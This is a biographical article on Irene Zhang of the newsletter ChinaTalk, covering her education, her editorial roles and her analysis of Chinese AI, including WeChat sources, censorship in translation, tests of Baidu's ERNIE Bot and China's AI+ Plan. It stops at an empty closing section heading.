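# Irene Zhang: education, career at ChinaTalk, and work on Chinese AI

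## Education, early work and roles at ChinaTalk

Irene Zhang is a writer and analyst at ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter and podcast on China, technology and US-China relations. Zhang covers Chinese artificial intelligence and, more broadly, Chinese technology, politics and culture. Zhang earned an undergraduate degree in History and English at Oxford and later a master's in East Asian Studies at Stanford, and started working for ChinaTalk part-time in 2022.

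Much of Zhang's recent writing is about Chinese companies that build large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their parameters (the numbers set by training) and run them, rather than only send requests to a service the owner controls, as with a closed model. In a ChinaTalk interview that Zhang co-hosted, rebroadcast in Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*, Zixuan Li of the Chinese developer Z.ai says openness makes business sense because American customers who will not use a Chinese company's servers can still run its model on their own chips.

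### ChinaTalk and Jordan Schneider

Jordan Schneider founded ChinaTalk and is its editor-in-chief. Schneider has degrees in history from Yale and in economics from Peking University's Yenching Academy, and previously worked for the research firm Rhodium Group and the hedge fund Bridgewater. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington lists Schneider as an adjunct fellow in technology and national security. ChinaTalk was a nights-and-weekends project for six years. Schneider went full time in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *2023 in review* (2023). ChinaTalk now calls itself a "hybrid think tank and media outlet" and lists a team of five, including Schneider and Zhang.

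The newsletter's readership has grown about sixfold since Zhang arrived. It had 12,000 free subscribers in mid-2022, by Schneider's count in a ChinaTalk half-year review (2022), and 30,000 at the end of 2023. In ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*, Schneider reported 65,000 subscribers for 2025 and 10,000 to 15,000 listens per podcast episode. ChinaTalk's *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* (2026) gives just over 75,000 subscribers at the middle of that year.

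It is harder to establish who these people are. In ChinaTalk's pitch to advertisers, Schneider claims thousands of senior officials and business leaders, including White House and Congressional staff, and more than two hundred subscribers at the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*. Schneider's annual review for ChinaTalk (2022), from the end of that year, had nearly the same wording, but with "over a hundred" subscribers at the three papers.

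Grants pay for some of ChinaTalk's work. Past funders include Coefficient Giving, Emergent Ventures and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models and competes with the Chinese labs Zhang writes about. Schneider wrote in the 2025 review that ChinaTalk accepted only unrestricted money, which donors cannot tie to a particular project.

At the end of 2022, Schneider wrote that ChinaTalk was covering AI more because of the previous few months' progress in large language models and image generators. By 2025, the newsletter was publishing more than 150 editions a year, and Chinese AI labs, policy and applications had become its main subject.

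### From Oxford to Stanford

Most public information about Zhang's education comes from two short, undated biographies. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada describes Zhang as a recent Oxford graduate and a former Junior Research Scholar at the foundation, where Zhang worked on data from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong for its Canada-Asia Sustainability Tracker. It also mentions Zhang's editing job at ChinaTalk and experience with unnamed employers in tech marketing, nonprofits and journalism. The later biography, from the online magazine China Books Review, describes Zhang as a master's candidate in Chinese politics at Stanford's Center for East Asian Studies and "previously" a fellow and research scholar at the foundation.

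On 23 May 2022 the Asian American Journalists Association announced that year's fellows for VOICES, its programme for student journalists. AAJA (2022) listed Zhang under the University of Oxford, so she was presumably still studying there or had only just finished. She was the only one of the 21 students from a university outside the United States. The fellows were to produce long-form projects online, with mentors from newsrooms such as the Associated Press and ProPublica, and present them in person at the association's convention. APF Canada's biography of Zhang refers to the fellowship in the past tense, so it must have been written after that summer.

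At about the same time, Schneider announced in his half-year review that ChinaTalk had "recently" taken on Zhang. The review mentions a July meetup in San Francisco and gives a count of 12,000 subscribers. ChinaTalk had 13,000 by September, which suggests that Schneider wrote the review between those two months. Zhang's exact starting day is unknown, but Zhang was at ChinaTalk by roughly the end of summer 2022.

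The Stanford biography also appears under a review that Zhang published on 12 October 2023, so Zhang was studying there by that autumn. ChinaTalk's current team page lists the master's as complete. Zhang therefore finished the degree at some point between October 2023 and late 2026. None of these organisations gives a year for the Oxford degree.

Zhang studied at Oxford before Stanford, though the exact dates are less clear. The foundation post may have been during or after the Oxford degree, but it had ended by the time Zhang was a master's candidate. Zhang very likely started at ChinaTalk before Stanford and certainly kept working there during the Stanford degree.

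Irene Zhang is a common name, but overlapping details indicate that these sources describe the same person. APF Canada's biography and the journalists' association both mention Oxford and the VOICES fellowship, and APF Canada and ChinaTalk both mention the editing job. The Stanford biography lists the same foundation post as APF Canada's and the same master's subject as ChinaTalk's team page.

### Reporting and criticism beyond AI

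In the 2023 review, Schneider credited Zhang with a "banner year covering tech and culture". The technology pieces included a test of Baidu's chatbot Ernie, a report on how to buy banned Nvidia chips in China and an article on Xi Jinping's views on artificial general intelligence. Zhang and a contributor who writes as L-Squared also compared Chinese models with OpenAI's GPT-4. The culture pieces included reviews of television dramas about Communist Party sex scandals and about EUV machines, which print the finest patterns on computer chips.

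Schneider's favourite was *the average chinese city*, a personal essay about Baoji, an industrial city of three million in Shaanxi province. Zhang used a summer visit to show what China's economic slowdown looked like away from the big coastal cities. Market reforms in the 1990s had closed most of the factories, and graduates now wanted to work for the state. That winter 4,718 candidates were to compete for 905 local civil service posts. Zhang compared average salaries for 2022 in the public sector (79,326 yuan) and the private sector (46,205 yuan). The essay rounds the private-sector figure to half the public-sector one, but it is closer to three-fifths. Baoji's population had been shrinking since 2010, and most children who went on to higher education left at eighteen and did not move back. The essay combines reportage with statistics, and Zhang's later writing on AI uses much the same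 method, drawing on Chinese material, some of it local and dull, that few English-language readers would otherwise see.

Zhang has also written for China Books Review, where *Tears of Salt* (Zhang, 2023) reviewed *Salt Town* by the journalist Yi Xiaohe. The book profiles ten women in Xianshi, a small town in Sichuan where Yi lived for 18 months. It was a bestseller in China but had no English translation at the time, and Zhang translated the quoted passages herself. She found the accounts of domestic violence powerful, but objected that Yi records suffering without asking what causes it. Yi does not ask, for example, why the local branch of the official women's federation wanted "visible wounds" before it would recognise abuse. The book ends fatalistically, with a 90-year-old former brothel keeper and a 17-year-old sex worker. Zhang objects that this leaves out the men who pay, the family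 that neglected the girl and the stagnant local economy. She argues that a reporter could have investigated the causes of rural women's poverty, starting with land inheritance through the male line and weak legal protection.

Chinese media had become hostile to feminists, and Yi had told the Shanghai news site The Paper that the book was not meant to stir up conflict between the sexes. In her review, Zhang said she thought this caution made sense but had left the book with less analysis.

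### Editor, analyst, co-host and author

Zhang's titles at ChinaTalk have changed and seem to have been used loosely. Schneider first described her as a "part-time employee". The extra help was meant to provide a transcript for every podcast episode and support more original reporting and annotated transcripts, but Schneider did not say how much of this work Zhang would do.

Zhang was usually called an editor for the next year or two. APF Canada wrote "the editor", but Zhang was not the only one. Schneider already had a longtime editor, Callan Quinn, when Zhang joined, and in 2023 Nicholas Welch did most of the editing, on more than sixty pieces. The introduction to Zhang's Baoji essay also uses the title, so Zhang wrote as well as edited. The title was still in use around January 2024, when, according to an episode description reproduced by the audio service Winamp, "editor Irene" joined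 Schneider and Ben Smith of the news site Semafor to discuss Chinese and Taiwanese television. Outsiders cannot see what Zhang changed in other people's articles.

By late 2025, Schneider was calling Zhang an analyst. Schneider introduced Zhang in the Z.ai interview as a "longtime" ChinaTalk analyst, though that period includes years when Zhang's title was editor. In the 2025 review, Schneider described deciding to build up a research team and named Zhang among the analysts whom ChinaTalk had "brought on". This cannot mean a first hiring, because Zhang had already been there for three years. It may mean more hours or a different job, but Schneider does not explain. ChinaTalk's current team page lists a managing editor and two analysts but gives Zhang no title, describing Zhang only as someone who writes about AI in China and other topics in technology, politics and culture.

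Zhang first co-hosted a ChinaTalk show in 2023, on mechanical keyboards. She co-hosted the Z.ai episode with Schneider and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. According to the transcript, Zhang asked Li the first question, about how Li had come to work in AI after moving back to China.

Bylines are the best evidence of authorship, but they also need careful reading. In its late-2025 index of AI posts, ChinaTalk credits Zhang alone with a comparison of the Chinese and American AI plans (9 September) and a guide to AI coverage on the Chinese app WeChat (4 November). The guide's subtitle calls it "community-generated", so some of the material came from readers. The byline on the written version of the Z.ai interview names Schneider, Zhang and Lily Ottinger, the managing editor. It omits Lambert, who asked many of the questions, and includes Ottinger, whom Schneider did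 not introduce as a host, so ChinaTalk's interview bylines are evidently not lists of the interviewers.

Zhang's clearest credit from 2026 is on ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), about the open-weight model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released that April. V4's own developers placed it three to six months behind the best systems. The article argues that the lab suffered from its status as a national champion. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had kept the team on research and built no large consumer business after the success of early 2025, and the lab then lost core staff to companies such as Tencent and ByteDance. It also carried more of the burden of proving that Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's, which the article links to a failed training run in 2025 that delayed V4 by months. The article acknowledges that this link is only probable, and the account of the failure relies on what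 unnamed insiders told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr.

ChinaTalk's mid-2026 roundup credits "Irene" with the research behind this argument and quotes a paragraph of the article as an example. But the article uses "we" throughout. It quotes at length from an earlier analysis by Schneider and a colleague, and ends with two poems that Schneider had DeepSeek V4 write about it. Claude drafted the English translations of the Chinese sources, and ChinaTalk edited them. Zhang certainly contributed to the research, but the credit does not cover every judgement in the article.

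## Finding, translating and questioning Chinese AI sources

Much of ChinaTalk's reporting relies on WeChat, the Tencent app that most people in China use to send messages, read articles and post updates. In November 2025, ChinaTalk published Zhang's *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, which explains how to follow AI on the app. It is for people who want to read Chinese coverage themselves, including those who don't know Chinese.

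### A guide to AI coverage on WeChat

The articles come from Official Accounts, publishing channels inside WeChat that users subscribe to. Anyone can open one, and new articles appear in subscribers' feeds, much as on the newsletter platform Substack. Government bodies, companies, and both state-run and independent news outlets use them. A button at the top of each article translates the full text, though Zhang considers the translation mediocre compared with ChatGPT's.

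Zhang groups the accounts mainly by what readers might want from them. The section on headlines starts with AI Era, which dates from 2015 and mixes repackaged Western stories with explanations of new research. It does little original reporting. QbitAI is similarly accessible, while Synced follows machine-learning research more closely. For business reporting, Zhang recommends 36Kr, "the TechCrunch of China", and TMTPost, which is strong on entrepreneurs and big technology companies.

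AIstory, the first account listed for human stories, is the one most like Zhang's own essay on Baoji. Its founder used to report for *Southern Weekly* and the Chinese *GQ*, and it covers subjects beyond labs, policymakers and investors. Zhang suggests starting with an intern's story about the AI company Manus's sudden move to Singapore, or an article on how DeepSeek created more busywork for low-level officials.

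The section on policy analysis lists a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose report summaries are dull but show what officials in Beijing are paying attention to. It also lists the in-house think tanks of Alibaba and Tencent. It includes a warning to take Alibaba's findings "with a grain of salt" because Alibaba owns the institute, but no such warning about Tencent's. The same caution should apply to Tencent, which also develops AI models and owns WeChat.

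Not all of these recommendations are Zhang's. A contributor called Bitwise suggested the three policy accounts, and Zilan Qian, who also writes for ChinaTalk, suggested the robotics outlet RoboSpeak. Another ChinaTalk writer, Afra, wrote the entries on the technology outlets Guixingren Pro (硅星人Pro) and GeekPark, and apparently the whole section on influencers. The label "influencers" is loose. It covers Cyber Zen Heart, whose owner runs a bar for AI founders in Beijing, but also LatePost, a business news outlet known for exclusive interviews with founders, and a semiconductor account so technical that Afra finds it boring.

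Official Accounts often restrict comments, which makes it hard to see what others in the field think of a story, so Zhang points readers to three other sites. CSDN, a developers' forum dating from 1999, has useful technical material. Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, has declined since its years of liberal debate in the 2010s, but researchers and engineers still post there. ChinaTalk's story on Kimi, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, relied heavily on Zhihu posts by the lab's engineers. The third site is Xiaohongshu, the social app also known as Rednote, where searching for AI terms eventually leads to professors, investors and many anonymous insiders trading rumours in the comments. Zhang recommends it for gauging the mood but calls the impression it gives unreliable.

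### What 36Kr cut from a ChinaTalk article

The guide's only detailed example of censorship involves an article translated from English into Chinese. In October 2025 Qian wrote for ChinaTalk about why American companies build AI girlfriends and Chinese companies build AI boyfriends. (Zhang had covered the Chinese side a year earlier in *China's AI Boyfriends*, which ChinaTalk credits to her, Lily Ottinger and Yiwen.) 36Kr then published a heavily abridged translation of Qian's article, and Zhang's guide includes Qian's list of what was cut.

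36Kr removed Qian's opening comparison between US regulators, who worry about children using companion apps, and Chinese regulators, who worry about social order and childbirth. It also dropped the section that linked the Chinese government's interest in AI boyfriends to low birth rates and to the government's own past use of the label "leftover women". The translation still mentioned the stigma, but not who had created it. 36Kr also cut a discussion of Talkie, a Chinese app that vanished from the US App Store, and of the security risks of such intimate software. It reduced the details of how the apps make money from sexual content to one general statement, and translated "inside the Great Firewall", China's system of internet controls, as "inside the Great Wall".

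Qian guesses that some cuts were political and others were for length, but mostly doesn't try to say which. An exception is the opening, which Qian thinks was an editorial cut because 36Kr had written its own introduction. Qian also connects the Great Wall substitution with censorship, and this is the most convincing case, since swapping one term for another saves no space. The missing section on birth rates is harder to judge, because it was the core of Qian's political argument but 36Kr was also shortening the whole article.

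The translation suggests that readers should be more careful with 36Kr when a story turns from companies to the state. But a single translation can't show how 36Kr handles its own reporting, which Zhang considers some of the best Chinese-language coverage of technology as a business.

### Translations credited to Zhang

One of ChinaTalk's most popular posts, *Deepseek*, published on 27 November 2024, is an annotated translation of a long interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Waves, a 36Kr brand, published the original in July 2024. The translators and editors added notes in brackets. Liang had otherwise stayed mostly out of public view. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* counts just two media interviews, both with Waves, and this was the second.

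ChinaTalk credits it to Jordan Schneider, Angela Shen, Zhang, Yiwen, Nicholas Welch and Alexa Pan. An earlier ChinaTalk listing omits only Pan, whom the editors presumably added later. Neither listing distinguishes translators from editors, so Zhang's share of the work is unknown.

The interviewer, Lily Yu, began with a price war. In May 2024 DeepSeek had released V2, an open-weight model that cost one yuan per million tokens to run, about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Competitors including ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response. Liang said this had come as a surprise, and that DeepSeek still made a small profit. Part of the saving came from a new design for attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each token to the others. This design needed only 5 to 13 per cent of the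 usual memory.

Yu asked why DeepSeek worked on model design when most Chinese companies copied Meta's Llama and built products on top of it. Liang answered that DeepSeek's aim was artificial general intelligence, and that Chinese labs were too inefficient to get there by copying. Liang estimated that they needed four times as much computing power as the world's best labs, twice as much because their model design and training were weaker and twice as much again because they learned less from their data. Liang said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were a problem for DeepSeek, but money never had been. Liang also promised to keep the models open, arguing that secrecy gives only a temporary lead and that the company's lasting advantage was its team. Nobody on the V2 team had come back to China from overseas.

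The notes are uneven. In one, Schneider argues that a sharp person in their twenties can advance AI algorithms without the years of experience that chipmaking requires. In an unsigned note, a translator suggests that Liang was referring to a television drama by Wong Kar-wai when he said DeepSeek had "accidentally" become a catfish. This is doubtful, because "catfish" is a common Chinese business metaphor for a newcomer that stirs up sluggish competitors.

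The translation also has two versions of a comment by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The introduction quotes him as saying that DeepSeek hired "unfathomable geniuses", while the interview has "inscrutable wizards". At least one of these must be Clark's English translated into Chinese and back. ChinaTalk printed the Chinese beside the first version, so bilingual readers can see how that wording came about.

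Some readers noticed the interview before DeepSeek became famous abroad. ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) summarised it on 31 December. ChinaTalk had written that DeepSeek's R1 model beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks, but the summary stated only that R1 "outperformed" o1. A commenter who had predicted on ChinaTalk in October 2023 that China would lag for a while thought the interview showed a big change in the country's AI culture. ChinaTalk still listed the translation among its top posts in 2026, with 326 likes.

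Zhang's second confirmed credit is from 28 January 2025, just after DeepSeek's cheap models set off a worldwide fall in technology shares. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang, Shen and Yiwen, 2025) combines a survey of Chinese media coverage with a translated summary of a closed-door meeting. Shixiang, a Chinese venture capital firm, had brought together dozens of AI researchers and investors for the meeting two days earlier. The article labels a technical stretch of the summary, points 18 to 48, as machine translation, which implies that people translated the rest. The survey wrongly dates Liang's second interview to November 2024, which is when ChinaTalk translated it.

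The meeting contradicted what ChinaTalk had told its readers two months earlier about DeepSeek's supply of chips. The introduction to the Liang interview had repeated analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. The summary of the meeting dismisses that number, which the head of the American company Scale AI had also given, and estimates 10,000 older A100 chips and possibly 3,000 H800s. It is hard to know which to believe, because the summary doesn't name its speakers and its estimate relies on public information, which would leave out any chips DeepSeek had kept secret.

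The participants estimated that China was three to nine months behind the United States, while outsiders had assumed two years. They also thought a company following others' discoveries needed only a tenth of the computing power. But they did not expect R1 to make future training cheaper, and they said no company had enough computing power. Having this in English was useful that week because many investors were drawing the opposite conclusion about demand for chips.

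It is unconfirmed whether Zhang worked on another large translation, ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, whose introduction credits the translation only to "we". It is an abridged transcript of AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026 with speakers from Zhipu (Z.ai), Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. The Chinese transcript came from Cyber Zen Heart, one of the accounts Afra had recommended in Zhang's guide. A reader on ChinaTalk pointed out that "front-end engineering" should probably have been "Forward Deployed Engineer", a term for an engineer who works on site with a customer.

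ChinaTalk now relies more on machine translation for first drafts. Zhang's September 2025 article on the AI+ Plan, the Chinese government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, used a side-by-side machine translation. For ChinaTalk's *The King of Unitree*, a 2026 translation of a magazine feature about a robotics company, Claude Opus 5 wrote the draft, and the team revised it and added comments. A translator credited on a piece like this would mostly have checked and annotated the draft.

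### Zhang's questions to Z.ai

Interviews let Zhang ask about things that Chinese articles leave out. On 29 October 2025, she, Schneider and Nathan Lambert interviewed Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product and generative AI strategy. *The Z.ai Playbook*, the episode's page on ChinaTalk, lists open source, role-playing and model training among the topics. Schneider asked the questions on open models and role-play, and Lambert asked most of the technical ones. Zhang asked more about Chinese society and the Chinese internet, according to Cognitive Revolution's machine-generated transcript.

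Li had told the other hosts that software developers in China feared for their jobs but that the general public seemed unworried. Zhang asked whether Chinese fears differed from American ones because Chinese society was more practical, job losses felt closer, or the economy was less market-driven. Li didn't take up any of these explanations. Li said that perhaps a million people followed the latest AI while a billion went to work every day unaffected by it, and that the more people learned, the more they would fear. Zhang then asked about the mood among junior engineers. Li replied that nobody at Z.ai was afraid because the company was short of staff, but that large companies might decide they needed only half of the people doing similar work, and those employees could only wait for their bosses to decide.

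Near the end, Zhang asked how Li would explain the value of the work to high-school students in Beijing or to a grandmother. Li found this difficult and could only describe Z.ai as a company like DeepSeek, which even children in kindergarten had heard of. Zhang suggested that AI's prominence in China had come directly from DeepSeek and the nationalism around it. Li agreed about the hype but did not discuss nationalism, and added that many students at Tsinghua, the university Z.ai grew out of, had probably never heard of Z.ai. Li thought Chinese people found AI more valuable than scary because it still made too many mistakes to scare them. Li's answers are one executive's impressions.

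Zhang asked which Chinese debates on AI the Western media tend to miss, but Li talked about Z.ai's own obscurity instead. Li cited a German professor who had just named Llama, Qwen and even Mistral as the models people were discussing, but not Z.ai's GLM. Lambert followed up on that point, and the hosts never returned to Zhang's question.

When asked about translating memes, Li said that Z.ai's models could even translate emoji. For example, a model should translate a whale emoji as "whale" in a sentence about animals, but as "DeepSeek" in a sentence about AI, where it may stand for the company. Zhang asked whether models needed this ability because Chinese internet talk is so cryptic. Li agreed, saying that people use animal emoji for companies with animals in their names or logos, and also abbreviate a lot. When Schneider asked where the training data came from, Li said that Z.ai studied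 public comment sections and made synthetic examples, since it couldn't collect private WeChat conversations. Social media companies would not buy a translation model that mistranslated comments.

Zhang also asked about demand outside the United States and China. Li first described Z.ai's two sales platforms, so Zhang asked again and got the company's own figures. India had the most users of the overseas service, and Indonesia was another huge market, but the United States brought in about half of overseas revenue because American customers bought more expensive plans. This shows why Z.ai cared so much about its American reputation even though most of its overseas users were elsewhere.

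Much of the Chinese internet now sits inside separate apps, with no unified open web. The WeChat guide had tried to help with this problem, and Zhang's question about AI search also concerned it. Li said that American developers had a similar problem, because Google offered no search interface for other companies' software and Microsoft was withdrawing Bing's. Li thought it more practical for an AI agent to log in to sites and read the pages itself, as Manus's agent did, but did not say whether Chinese apps would allow this.

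Lambert asked about the pace of releases and learned that Z.ai published a model within several hours of finishing its training. The transcript garbles Zhang's follow-up, which seems to have been about whether Z.ai timed its releases to coincide with anything. Li replied that a week would be preferable, so that benchmark companies, cloud providers and makers of coding tools could try each model first, but that the company considered the open release itself the main event. This left Li two or three hours to tell partners abroad about a new model, when some of them might be asleep.

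## Analysis of Chinese chatbots and AI policy

Two articles written solely by Zhang directly address how Chinese politics shapes AI. In the first, from 2023, Zhang tested a chatbot. The second, from 2025, compares the national AI plans of China and the United States.

### Testing Baidu's ERNIE Bot

Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened its chatbot ERNIE Bot to the public on 30 August 2023, after five months of invitation-only access. Zhang and the ChinaTalk team tried it within days, with research help from Wu Fan and Caithrin Rintoul. In *How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure* (Zhang, 2023), published on 5 September, Zhang inferred from the launch that regulators were reasonably confident the bot was politically reliable. Newer models have since replaced the version Zhang tested, so the article is now mainly of historical interest.

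The testers ran into two kinds of block. When a conversation drifted towards a sensitive subject, the typing box disappeared and they had to start a new conversation. ERNIE also rejected some questions outright, such as whether Taiwan should be independent. Zhang found it bizarre that ERNIE rejected "Why is Hawaii a part of the US?", which has nothing to do with China. A crude filter on questions about who owns a territory would explain it.

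ERNIE refused to help draft a letter to the American president expressing an interest in politics, but it wrote one to Joe Biden about American society that praised free elections and complained of "election manipulation". Zhang concluded that hypothetical prompts could draw out views that direct questions did not. Both prompts asked for a letter, though, so the difference may have come from the wording or from chance.

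Some of ERNIE's answers were copied text. When asked why Myanmar's junta faced opposition, it combined a few fragments and ended the conversation. The answer included a protester's words, which Zhang traced to Chinese news reports from 2021. When asked about ethnic minorities' right to self-determination, ERNIE reproduced part of a Chinese government white paper on human rights in 2013, which did not answer the question. Zhang suspected that the safety restrictions pushed ERNIE towards "trusted" sources whenever a subject was risky. That is plausible, but a weak model might also repeat official text on subjects where censors have left little other training data.

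Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE, was supposed to be especially good at Chinese. Zhang tested this with the internet slang phrase "kidney slicing in northern Myanmar", which refers to alleged organ harvesting by criminal gangs. The phrase uses a folk word for kidney whose first character alone means "waist". ERNIE misread the word as "waist", invented a local punishment in which people are cut open at the waist, and condemned the practice at length. Zhang also found ERNIE noticeably less accurate than ChatGPT on general knowledge and would not have trusted it with research.

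### How often Chinese models refuse

A few prompts can show that a chatbot filters its answers, but not how often. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) measured the frequency of filtering with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew up the list in June 2023, two months before ERNIE's public launch, using events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models, generally in 100 separate conversations per model.

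BaiChuan refused 60.23 per cent of the questions when asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, ERNIE Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between zero and 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models that Pan and Xu checked for accuracy. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

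Pan and Xu considered explanations for the refusals other than government rules. If Chinese training data were the cause, the Chinese models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were simply worse, or built for a different market, the gap between them and the American models should be just as wide on less sensitive questions. It was much narrower on the 30 questions of that kind.

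ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Those rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and require many of them to pass a security assessment before release. ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

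The study supports Zhang's main observation and probably understates how often ERNIE's users were blocked. Pan and Xu sent their questions through the developer interface, so they did not count conversations that the consumer app shut down entirely. In separate manual tests, they saw ERNIE do just what Zhang had described and then erase the conversation from the user's history. They also found that DeepSeek would not give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, a refusal as odd as the one about Hawaii. The reason may be that nearby rocks carry inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

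American models also mishandle some political requests. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes its tests, which included requests for flyers and poems criticising governments. Fortune (2026) reported that American models sometimes acted as though authoritarian countries' speech restrictions applied to users elsewhere; the testers were in Australia. This is compatible with the low refusal rates that Pan and Xu found, because writing a protest flyer is a different task from answering a factual question.

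### The AI+ Plan and the US AI Action Plan

By 2025 Zhang was writing about government strategy as well as products. *China's New AI Plan* (Zhang, 2025) compares the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July, with the State Council's opinion on "Artificial Intelligence+", or AI+. Zhang correctly puts the releases 34 days apart but misdates the Chinese one to 28 August. The Chinese plan came out on 26 August, according to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), on the Chinese government's website.

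The White House science office, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and the National Security Advisor led work on the American plan. The State Council, which coordinates China's ministries and provinces, issued the Chinese one. Zhang inferred that much of the bureaucracy contributed, which would explain why the Chinese plan ranges from industrial research to methods in philosophy. Ambitious local officials would study it for hints about what Beijing rewards, while American agencies would have to negotiate over a list of recommendations. Zhang did not assume that the Chinese plan would work better, because the American one had more detail on procedure and Chinese political campaigns have produced disasters as well as successes.

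In the plan's headline targets, the State Council (2025) wanted the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Zhang paraphrases this as the share of "the country" that will have adopted them, but the official text does not specify whether the rate counts people, companies or devices. Zhang acknowledges that there is no objective way to measure success and calls the targets "more symbolic than rigorous". The United States Studies Centre in Sydney also found no guidance on measurement.

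Zhang expected officials to act on the targets anyway, and in Chongqing they did. The municipal government's AI+ plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), brought the 70 per cent target forward to 2026 and set one of 80 per cent for 2027. Its five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), kept the national target for 2030. The industry ministry, MIIT (2026), and other agencies also published opinions on AI in manufacturing. CSET's English translation, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes a goal of selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. These documents show that officials are writing plans, but they don't yet show that more people are using AI.

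Zhang reads the AI+ Plan as a programme for using AI widely rather than for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. Professor Gong Ke described it the same way at Davos in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*. But the State Council also wanted more basic research on models and very large computing clusters, so it had some interest in advanced AI too.

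Later policy documents have largely supported Zhang's reading. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, continues AI+ and adds a modest reference to AGI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the writer Johanna Costigan notes that the plan encourages "exploration" of paths towards general-purpose AI, using the Chinese term that also means AGI. The government's annual work report, which covers nearer-term priorities, does not mention AGI.

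According to Zhang, the State Council's plan gives AI safety a single item at the very end. That item, the last of 14 numbered sections, covers opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms, along with monitoring and emergency response. The plan also mentions risk under global cooperation and calls elsewhere for better security assessments, so it addresses safety slightly more than Zhang suggests. Zhang's stronger evidence is an interview with Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the plan and said the drafters had agreed that a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk.

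The plan also allows for trial and error, from which Zhang concludes that worries about a model saying something "impolitic" will not dramatically hamper adoption. This conclusion goes beyond the text, which applies that tolerance to the development of applications and keeps the system for assessing and registering AI services in place. Pan and Xu recount that only months earlier, the internet regulator had run a campaign that led companies to strengthen their political filters. Zhang may still be right about adoption, since factories rarely need software that can discuss politically sensitive topics such as Taiwan.

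Zhang shows that the Chinese and US governments both treated open source as strategic. The State Council wanted universities to reward students and teachers for open-source work and hoped for projects with international influence. The Trump administration called open models "geostrategic" and wanted leading ones founded on American values. Its main measure was to give academics and startups easier access to computing power. Zhang links both policies to the shock of DeepSeek's success. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute points out in the DigiChina forum that, despite Beijing's support for open source, the new five-year plan leaves labs such as Alibaba free to become more closed.

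### Jobs

Zhang argues that Beijing may accept large job losses. The American plan is labelled "worker-first" and provides for training electricians and other technicians to build AI infrastructure, but it provides only for a study of existing data on AI's wider effects. Zhang considers the Chinese plan more aggressive about replacing people. The State Council wanted AI agents and unstaffed services to spread through software, finance, law, transport and trade, at a time when service jobs and gig work were absorbing China's surplus labour.

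The State Council's plan includes a passage on protecting employment, which Zhang calls weak because it does not order any ministry or region to secure jobs. In Zhang's translation, officials should assess the risks that AI applications pose to employment, but in the translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they should use AI to assess employment risk. Zhang's version fits better because the rest of the sentence discusses reducing the impact on jobs. A nearby line directs AI agents towards dangerous work and jobs with labour shortages. Zhang does not mention this line, which makes the plan look less hostile to workers.

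Zhang cites the restructuring of state-owned enterprises as a precedent. Between 1995 and 2001, these enterprises laid off 34 million people, a third of their employees, and Beijing persisted despite major unrest. It also disregarded jobs in its effort to stop Covid-19 infections. Workers still have no independent unions to resist such decisions. Zhang concludes only that the plan "opens up the possibility" of the state putting workers aside again.

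Zhang's Wuhan example is weaker. She writes that robotaxis had displaced traditional jobs there and that the government had "no meaningful template of action". But Lawfare reports that after taxi drivers petitioned the city in 2024, the authorities froze approvals for new Baidu robotaxis and the company's expansion to more cities for several months. This response was improvised, but it came a year before Zhang's article. Sheehan adds in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the Communist Party pays close attention to what makes people angry or anxious online.

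Beijing has since become more openly concerned about AI's effect on jobs. In January 2026 the labour ministry announced that China would issue official documents on the subject, according to ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*. That August, Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese technology giants had cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI, while urban unemployment stayed around 5 per cent. The government has evidently not stopped companies from cutting jobs, but it seems more worried about job losses than it was in the 1990s.

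### National security and international rivalry

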